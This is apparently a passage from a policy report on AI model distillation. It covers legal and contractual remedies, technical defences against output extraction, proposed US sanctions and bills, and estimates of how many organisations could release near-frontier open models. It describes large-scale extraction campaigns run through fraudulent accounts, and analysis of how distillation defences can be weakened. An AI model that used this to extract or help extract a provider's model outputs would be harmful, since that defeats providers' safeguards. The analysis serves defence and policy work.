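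No provider appears to have sued another developer over distillation by early December 2026, so these theories remain untested. A provider that sued might have to explain in court how it detects distillers, and the defendant would certainly bring up the provider's own training data. American laboratories trained on text they scraped from the internet, perhaps sometimes in breach of websites' terms, and copyright owners are suing them over it. Just Security accepts that the comparison is awkward, but replies that the Chinese firms used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and that the government's interest in security does not depend on whether American companies behaved well.

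Contracts should work better against American developers, which have assets and staff within reach of American courts. Musk's partial admission about xAI suggests that some of the conduct these contracts forbid happens in the United States, although, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, AI companies have talked about distillation as a Chinese problem for most of the past year.

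### Technical defences and their cost to customers

Some technical defences limit what a customer can see. Providers once commonly returned the probabilities of individual tokens, but many have since restricted them. OpenAI and Anthropic now show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces. A student model learns less from summaries but still learns a good deal, as Anthropic's own test on software repair tasks showed. Summaries also make it harder for honest customers to find out why an answer went wrong, because they can no longer read the full reasoning.

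*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a feature Anthropic introduced in October 2026 that stops users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Developers who edit that history for innocent reasons, such as shortening it to save money, may have to change their software.

Identity checks are meant to keep distillers from getting access at all. Anthropic's terms require customers to help verify who they are and how they use Claude. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. These routes also serve students, independent researchers and new companies, who may find it hardest to prove that they are legitimate. Identity checks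 also do little if a verified company resells its access.

Providers also search their traffic for signs of distillation, such as the repetitive, narrowly focused requests that exposed the Chinese campaigns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have shared information about such attempts since April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing should help, because a firm banned by one provider often moves to another. But Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

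Traffic analysis will also flag some honest customers, and because distillers are rare, the honest customers flagged could outnumber them. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a million business accounts and 500 belong to distillers. A test that catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else would flag 475 distillers and about 5,000 honest customers. A provider may therefore hesitate to close accounts automatically. Companies that test models or generate a lot of synthetic data for permitted uses are especially likely to look suspicious.

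Watermarks help to prove distillation after it has happened. The provider makes certain word choices slightly more common, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can find. If a student model learns the pattern, the provider can detect it in the student's text. That could supply evidence that a firm trained on the provider's outputs, which the accusers of Chinese firms have found much harder to get than evidence that the firms collected them. It would not show who collected the text, because a firm could have taken it from a public website.

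The most ambitious defences alter the outputs so that a model trained on them learns less. In antidistillation sampling, the provider uses a small model to stand in for the unknown student model. Each time the provider's own model, the teacher, chooses a token, the method estimates which options would make the stand-in worse if it trained on them, and makes the teacher more likely to choose those. The provider can set the strength of this effect. At zero, the teacher answers normally. Higher settings make its text less useful for training but also more often wrong.

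The method makes the teacher less accurate for honest customers too. In tests on school mathematics problems, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% when the provider accepted a 20% fall in the teacher's. Few businesses would pay for a model that had become that much less reliable. If a teacher answers correctly 70% of the time, a customer who needs a correct answer must ask 1.4 times on average, even if every problem is equally hard.

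Large providers do alter outputs, but apparently in milder ways. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) counts summarising a model's reasoning as one such defence. It also cites leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which showed that Anthropic adds descriptions of fake tools to some sessions.

### How to judge a defence

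Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can't be judged without first specifying what the distiller can do. They want every test to state how many requests the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the provider's interface lets it send and see. Most published tests assumed a distiller that sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back, but a company with money and skilled engineers would try harder.

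A repeat test of antidistillation sampling shows how much the assumptions matter. It used 5,231 school mathematics problems, a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. Changing only the assumed number of requests could reduce the estimated harm to the student from about 40% to a few percent. A single change to the interface also removed most of the protection. The experiment covered one defence and small models, so it does not show that the defences providers use today fail, but it does show that a claim such as "this halves a student's accuracy" means little unless its assumptions are stated.

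They advise basing the distiller's assumed budget on what it could realistically afford compared with its next best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. That budget is large for a firm that would otherwise need millions of dollars' worth of compute. The test should also allow a distiller at least as many requests as an honest customer needs, since the customer will ask again after a wrong answer. A provider should repeat the test whenever its interface changes. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence with an exaggerated reputation may be worse than none, because companies and policymakers will rely on it and stop looking for a better one.

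Anthropic says its October defences cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%, but the quantity of data matters less than what a student model can learn from the remainder. A campaign as large as Alibaba's, at 151 million exchanges in three months, would still yield 15 million after a 90% cut and 1.5 million after a 99% cut. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the models it distilled from R1. The comparison is rough, because an exchange in a long coding task may contain much less than one of DeepSeek's examples, but even a very large cut can leave a determined firm with a useful dataset. The cut would hurt more if the firm needed fresh examples of many different skills.

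### Penalties and bills in Congress

Just Security thinks technical defences will always fall short because they don't change the incentives. A firm that distils an American model gains a great deal, and the worst a provider can do is close its accounts. The article therefore proposes penalties that the US government would increase in three steps, with clear conditions for lifting them:

1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, its export blacklist. American companies would then need a licence to supply them with controlled technology, and the department would normally refuse one.
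2. The president would use emergency economic powers to forbid American cloud companies to supply these firms with computing power for training. The order would also allow sanctions on individual researchers and executives, and on the resellers that ran the fraudulent accounts.
3. If the firms still did not stop, the government would freeze them out of the American financial system and threaten foreign companies that helped them.

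The first step requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a firm threatens US security or foreign policy, which is much easier to show than a breach of trade-secret law. The argument about incentives is sound but limited, and the Entity List's record is discouraging. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic says Zhipu was still collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale in mid-2026. A listing can limit a firm's access to chips and software, but it can't stop a reseller from passing on text. Just Security also cites evidence that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to avoid the restrictions.

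Penalties might deter a company with more to lose, such as Alibaba, which sells to customers around the world and relies on foreign investors. The second and third steps would threaten much more of its business than of a small laboratory's, but they would also carry greater risks for the United States. According to Just Security, China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and sanctions would disrupt foreign companies that have built Chinese models into their work.

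Lambert's *The distillation panic* (May 2026) notes that American companies such as Nvidia also distil other firms' models, so a broad law against distillation could deter them too if it failed to separate fraud from ordinary training on outputs. Lambert also thinks chip restrictions matter far more. This does not answer Just Security's point about deterrence, but it suggests that a successful crackdown would achieve less than its supporters expect.

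The Trump administration has tried to draw this distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Kratsios defending "legitimate AI distillation" as vital to open innovation while condemning covert, industrial-scale distillation. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". As of mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not listed any company over distillation. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for such listings in mid-November.

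Three bills in Congress would go further, though none appears to have become law by early December 2026:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Have the Commerce Department identify distillers and the resellers that help them, publish a list, and start the process of blacklisting them | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April |
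| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Deter foreign adversaries from extracting the capabilities of American models | Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it on 5 August, and it went to the Banking Committee |
| Bipartisan bill on federal guidance | Have the standards agency NIST develop guidance against distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence | Reported on 22 October |

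The House bill is the furthest along. A House committee approved it a day before the White House released its memo, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that under the bill a government committee would vote on whether to put each identified firm on the Entity List, and the president could add financial sanctions. The BLADE Act in the table is the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), and *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the third bill. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

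*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) calls the House bill a strong starting point but warns that it could discourage legitimate research. The main criticism it reports is that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service to define the offence. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at short notice, so a company could in effect rewrite the grounds for a federal sanction. Critics would require deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each firm, because otherwise it might rely on accusations from the firm's competitors.

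### Keeping the best models from general sale

Providers can stop distillers from collecting outputs by denying them access to the model. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers, which would make it hard for laboratories with less compute to keep up through distillation. Restricting access is the strongest measure available to a provider because it doesn't depend on spotting a distiller among millions of accounts, and a short list of known customers is much easier to check and monitor.

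Withholding its best model is the most expensive way for a provider to stop others training on its outputs, because the provider gives up customer fees it needs to train the next one. Honest customers also lose all access to the model, including researchers who study it and people who could use it to defend computer systems.

A company may also gain little by withholding its model if its rivals don't withhold theirs. A distiller needs only one strong teacher model and can switch to another provider's, as Moonshot reportedly did. A provider that keeps selling gains the distillers and honest customers that its rivals turn away. Withholding therefore works well only if every company near the frontier does it, which competition makes difficult.

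Most providers would probably withhold a model for a limited time, or sell a smaller model distilled from it. If they withhold it, distillers get the same outputs some months later. If they sell a smaller one, distillers learn from a weaker teacher model, though perhaps not a much weaker one, given how well OpenAI's mini models do in comparisons by human voters. Either way, followers could stay close to the best model on sale while falling further behind the best one in existence. An outsider who compared only public models would not notice the growing gap.

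Kevin Xu, in Interconnected, doubts that delayed or restricted releases would change much, because laboratories inside large technology companies can fall back on other data, such as ByteDance's videos or usage data from Xiaomi's devices. When he wrote, Anthropic had accused only independent laboratories of distillation, but it has since attributed the largest known campaign against it to Alibaba, another large technology company. That campaign weakens Xu's claim that a cutoff would hardly affect such companies, although Alibaba may have used Claude for convenience rather than out of need.

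### What followers would still have

After a complete cutoff, followers would still have everything they had already collected. Alibaba's stored exchanges do not expire, and developers can train new base models on them. Anyone can also download public collections of reasoning traces such as OpenThoughts. These resources will gradually become less useful, especially for coding agents, because they do not cover the new software and new kinds of task that keep appearing.

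Open-weight models are a more lasting substitute, since a firm can ask them new questions. Unlike with a closed model, the firm can also run the teacher on its own chips and read its full probabilities, which makes on-policy distillation possible. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, this method passed on more of the teachers' improvement than fine-tuning on text did. A somewhat weaker open teacher could therefore be as useful as a stronger closed one in some subjects.

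The supply of open teachers is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that companies often change their minds about publishing weights. Baidu began publishing its models after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Meta has backed away from its earlier commitment to openness and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Some of the best open teachers may also owe part of their ability to closed American models. If so, cutting off access to those closed models would slow the improvement of the open teachers too, and later that of the models other firms train on them.

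Epoch AI and Xu seem to disagree about how much a cutoff would matter, but a rough calculation suggests that both could be right. Suppose a closed frontier teacher cuts the compute a firm needs by a factor of five, and that stored data and open teachers would still cut it by a factor of two. Without the closed teacher, the firm would need 2.5 times as much compute to reach the same capability. Suppose also that the firm doubles its compute every year, while better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, the range that Epoch AI cites. Losing the teacher would then delay the firm in reaching any given level by about five to nine months, or by eight to fifteen months if it had no open teachers or stored data.

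The savings in this example are guesses, but they show why "temporary" can mislead. The firm keeps improving at its old rate, as Xu expects, but its rivals do too. It therefore stays five to nine months further behind them unless it catches up another way, perhaps with purchased expert data, more chips or better engineering. A cutoff could remove some firms from a forecast that counts only developers within six months of the leaders. But if the concern is a fixed level of ability, such as skill at finding software flaws, the cutoff would only delay those firms by months.

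## How many more organisations could release a near-frontier model

Every organisation that distils needs a base model, and how close it can come to the frontier depends largely on where it gets one. Large trainers train their own base model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Smaller trainers train one with less compute and improve it with a stronger model's outputs. Many more organisations are fine-tuners, which only fine-tune a base model that somebody else has published. A compute-based count at the EU's threshold includes only the large trainers.

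### What each group needs

A large trainer needs several thousand advanced chips. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 8.4 million GPU-hours, or 3,900 chips running for 90 days, and would cost about $17 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as many GPU-hours and cost ten times as much. These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so the total cost of developing a model is probably several times higher.

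The 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI and Saudi Aramco. Alibaba and Moonshot have probably crossed the threshold since. Amazon may have too, as it is one of five companies that together hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Adding all three would bring the total to 15. If the ratio of models to developers stayed at its mid-2025 level, the forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026 would give an upper figure of 28 developers. Not all developers above the threshold are near the frontier, and Inflection's two models, for example, only just reach 10^25 FLOP.

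A smaller developer can manage with about a third of the compute. Repeating V3's training would take 1,300 chips for 90 days. The firm also needs a stronger model's outputs and the infrastructure to run reinforcement learning, which can be a large engineering project. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which a model can attempt tasks, while training and testing its 2026 flagship. Few firms will need that many, but none can get this infrastructure by distilling a stronger model.

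DeepSeek was a smaller trainer when it released R1, and Moonshot was too when it released Kimi K2 a few months later. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the model uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos's figures suggest that perhaps twenty organisations were between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP in training compute at the end of 2024, though most had no model near the frontier.

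The developers of K2-Horizon, an open model whose name doesn't link it to any of the accused firms, may be a more recent example. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the model has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token.

At that rate, its developers would have to train it on about 72 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, four times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. *K2-Horizon* reports that the model leads the open-weight models in its comparison on two benchmarks and comes second on eight more. A count of developers whose models reach 10^25 FLOP would probably miss this model's developers, whether or not they trained it on a stronger model's outputs.

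Fine-tuners need the least compute, but the best open base models now take a lot of memory to train. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. One pass through a dataset as large as the one DeepSeek used for its students would take about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly $4,600 at DeepSeek's costs. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* calculates that K3's weights alone take up 5.56 terabytes at 16-bit precision, which would fill about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training all the weights also requires storing the corrections to them and other intermediate results, which brings the total to tens of terabytes, or several hundred chips. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model need far less memory.

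Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that the programming-tools company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. Most of the thousands of fine-tuners could publish only a variant of a model that is already public.

### The training compute of the six accused firms

A compute-based count can miss only firms below its threshold. A count of organisations that have trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP would include Zhipu AI however many American models it had distilled, because it trained GLM-4 with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether the count misses any of the six firms in the US agencies' advisory therefore depends on how much training compute each has used.

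Most of the compute estimates below come from Epoch AI. For four newer models, the table instead gives the number of training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, calculated from the number of parameters each model uses per token.

| Firm | Model | Training compute | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
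| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.2 | Reaches 10^25 at 30–42 trillion tokens | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP (speculative) | Probably above |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Reaches 10^25 at 16 trillion tokens | Probably above |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Reaches 10^25 at 34 trillion tokens | Unclear |
| MiniMax | M3 | Reaches 10^25 at 72 trillion tokens | Probably below |
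| StepFun | Step 4 | No estimate | Unknown |

Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens, chips or GPU-hours it used for K3. If it used only the 15.5 trillion tokens of K2's pre-training, K3 took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold. It probably used more. Epoch AI's compute estimate for K2.5 implies about 30 trillion tokens, if that model uses as many parameters per token as K2. K3 would have taken 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP with 30 trillion tokens, and would have needed 160 trillion to reach 10^26.

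Three of the six firms are therefore probably above 10^25 FLOP, and a count at that threshold would miss MiniMax and perhaps DeepSeek and StepFun. The omission was larger in mid-2025, when Epoch AI's list included only Zhipu AI of the six, and it has shrunk because the firms have grown under a fixed threshold.

Counting models gives a different result from counting organisations. Zhipu AI is in the count of organisations because of GLM-4, but a forecast of models above 10^25 FLOP would leave out its much newer GLM-4.7, which took only about a third as much compute.

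None of the known figures is close to 10^26 FLOP, so a count at that threshold would miss all six firms. It would also miss OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold that moves with the frontier has the same problem, since even K3 probably used less than a tenth of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Kimi K2.5 shows that training-compute thresholds can be a poor guide to capability. It scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Grok 4 scores 147.4 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, and the margins of error overlap. Yet Grok 4 took about 86 times as much training compute as K2.5, and GPT-5 about 11 times as much.

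Training methods improved in the nearly six months between the releases of GPT-5 and Moonshot's K2.5. At the rates Epoch AI cites, this would explain a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, leaving a factor of five to nine unexplained. Distillation could account for much of the remainder, since Epoch AI thinks it could produce a several-fold saving, but so could Moonshot's engineering. 华尔街见闻 reports that changes to K3's design and training made it almost 2.5 times as efficient to train, and does not mention another company's outputs.

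### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag on its index at three months. Between January and May 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

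Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It divides each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching each level and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached them 4.3 months later. In the most recent data, open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones.

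This is probably because developers of open models train on tasks resembling the public tests, or on leaked questions. A firm that distils can do this unintentionally if it asks the teacher model for the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain. But the figure from private benchmarks may be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' faulty installations can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one private benchmark, which may have made closed models look better.

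Estimates for a single model can differ just as widely. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's broader index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A firm that wants its model to look close to the frontier has good reason to focus on coding agents, which is largely what MiniMax and Alibaba used Claude for.

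The risk of releasing a model openly depends more on its hacking skill than on its average score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026. The model matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

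The most recent broad comparison, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights became public on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because Moonshot had released nothing better. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so there is no steady trend.

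Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide recent history into three periods and find that in each period open models take about half as long as in the one before to catch the closed model that began it. An updated R1 took 8.5 months to catch the first reasoning models, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, the model they chose to begin the agentic period. But GPT-5.2 came out at about the same time as Opus 4.5 and did better on their tests, and an open model took six months to pass it. Three periods are not much evidence of a trend, especially when the starting model for each is debatable.

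These comparisons also measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, 105 days before the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability. Ergo had only just reached Fable 5's level, so its lag is about nine months if measured from February, instead of six if measured from Fable 5's release.

### The count at three, six and twelve months

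The table below gives a rough estimate of how many organisations could publish a model within a given distance of the best public model in early December 2026. It includes companies that could publish such a model but choose not to, and leaves out fine-tuners that would only republish an open model with small changes. The ranges are judgements based on the examples and measurements above.

| Group | Three months behind or less | Six months or less | Twelve months or less |
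|---|---|---|---|
| Large trainers | 3–5 | 5–9 | 9–15 |
| Smaller trainers | 0–1 | 0–3 | 4–10 |
| Fine-tuners | 0 | 0–1 | 1–5 |
| All organisations | 3–6 | 5–13 | 14–30 |
| Missed by a count at 10^25 FLOP | 0–1 | 0–4 | 5–15 |

With a three-month limit, the count includes only the leading American companies and perhaps Moonshot, which qualified on 4 November but was just outside the limit a month later. Moonshot probably uses enough training compute to be included in a count at 10^25 FLOP anyway. Distillation may have helped Moonshot get this close to the frontier, but it adds few organisations that such a count would miss.

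The six-month limit adds Amazon, though Ergo came within a week of missing it. Zhipu AI and Alibaba are also plausible candidates. These are again mostly companies with a great deal of compute. The timeline of important open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) supports a low figure. Its six entries for 2025 come from six organisations, but all four for 2026, up to August, come from Zhipu AI and Moonshot. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* likewise reports that K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July, when the next-highest-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1.

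At twelve months the omission becomes substantial. A model has to match only the best closed models of December 2025, and GLM-5.2 outscored one of them, GPT-5.2, on the tests by Cloutier and colleagues. Any organisation that can match GLM-5.2 therefore probably qualifies. MiniMax, StepFun, Xiaomi, Thinking Machines Lab and the developers of K2-Horizon are candidates, as is DeepSeek if V4 Pro is below the threshold. Some of them may be large trainers, and there may be other candidates that outsiders have not noticed.

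These counts would be smaller if they were based on the private benchmarks. If the best open models are eight to ten months behind, no developer that publishes its best model belongs in the three-month or six-month column, and only a few would remain in the twelve-month column. Counts based only on coding-agent performance would be larger. Anyone using such a count has to decide which abilities matter before deciding how many months to allow.

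A count at 10^26 FLOP misses far more organisations than one at 10^25. Only Anthropic and xAI have models with published compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP, so at twelve months the count could miss more than ten organisations. Many of these are large companies, such as Alibaba, that a count at 10^25 FLOP includes. The choice of threshold can therefore matter more than distillation.

Distillation also doesn't account for every organisation in the bottom row of the table. Some smaller trainers would get within twelve months of the frontier through good engineering, and some use their own models as teachers. Moonshot built nine teachers of its own for K3, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort. The bottom row is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of organisations that distillation adds.

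### New abilities and wider copying

The number of organisations is also an imperfect measure of risk, because a second open model with the same abilities as the first adds much less risk than the first did. A model distilled from a closed teacher can make an ability openly available for the first time, while one distilled from an open teacher mostly has abilities that anyone could already get by downloading the teacher.

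GLM-5.3 may be an example of distillation bringing a new ability to the public, if it owes much to the hacking solutions that Anthropic says Zhipu AI collected from an American company's model. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Closed models had reached similar hacking ability six to seven months earlier, but their providers still controlled who could use them.

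Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released on 15 July 2026, is an example of how copying can spread to more developers. Fortune reports that the company used Kimi K2.5 to generate data for the early part of Inkling's fine-tuning. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights in January, so anyone with enough chips to run K2.5 already had access to whatever Inkling learned from it. Inkling may also have abilities that came from its base model and later training.

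Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build on Chinese open models. Looking for distillation only in China would therefore leave them out of a count of organisations that could release a near-frontier model.

Copying still adds some risk. A student model may be much smaller than its teacher, so people who could never run a model like K3 can run the student on ordinary hardware. A student trained on several open teachers can also combine skills that no single model had before. Having more developers at the same level also makes open release harder to stop. If Moonshot and Zhipu AI kept their next models private, a third organisation that had learned from their earlier ones might release its own model instead.

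### When one open model teaches the next

A firm can train its model on the outputs of an openly released one, and a third firm can then train on the outputs of that model. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's methods may have reached Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling through Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, without Thinking Machines Lab having to break Anthropic's terms. A provider can block a distiller's access to its model, but it cannot stop everyone else from training on the model the distiller has published.

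Each step in such a chain takes time. K2.5 was nearly six months old when Inkling came out. If open models are four months behind the frontier when they appear, a student that added nothing of its own would be about ten months behind at release. Chains of open teachers therefore add organisations mainly to the twelve-month count. Some ability may also be lost at each step. If each student kept 95% of its teacher's performance, the third student in a chain would have 86% of the original model's.

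These losses are not inevitable, because a student model can outperform its teacher. Anthropic says Moonshot's campaigns targeted its Opus models, and K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, above Claude Opus 4.8's 55.7. On 35 benchmarks selected by Moonshot, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Fable 5 on 12. However, Opus 4.8 may not have been one of K3's teachers, and K3 also benefited from Moonshot's own reinforcement learning and a very large base model. Moonshot's selection included no tests of hacking, biology or long documents, and hardly any serious mathematics.

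Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their set of public tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. This fits the larger lag on private benchmarks. A student model can outperform its teacher on the tasks its developer trained it for and still be weaker on the many tasks left out of that training.

Epoch AI argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a firm catch up, and that only better methods or data of its own could take it past the frontier. But it adds that a firm close to the leaders needs a smaller advance to overtake them. Until now, a closed model has usually reached a dangerous ability months before an open one, which gives governments and software companies some time to prepare. They could lose that time if an open-weight developer passed the frontier, which none of those described here has done.
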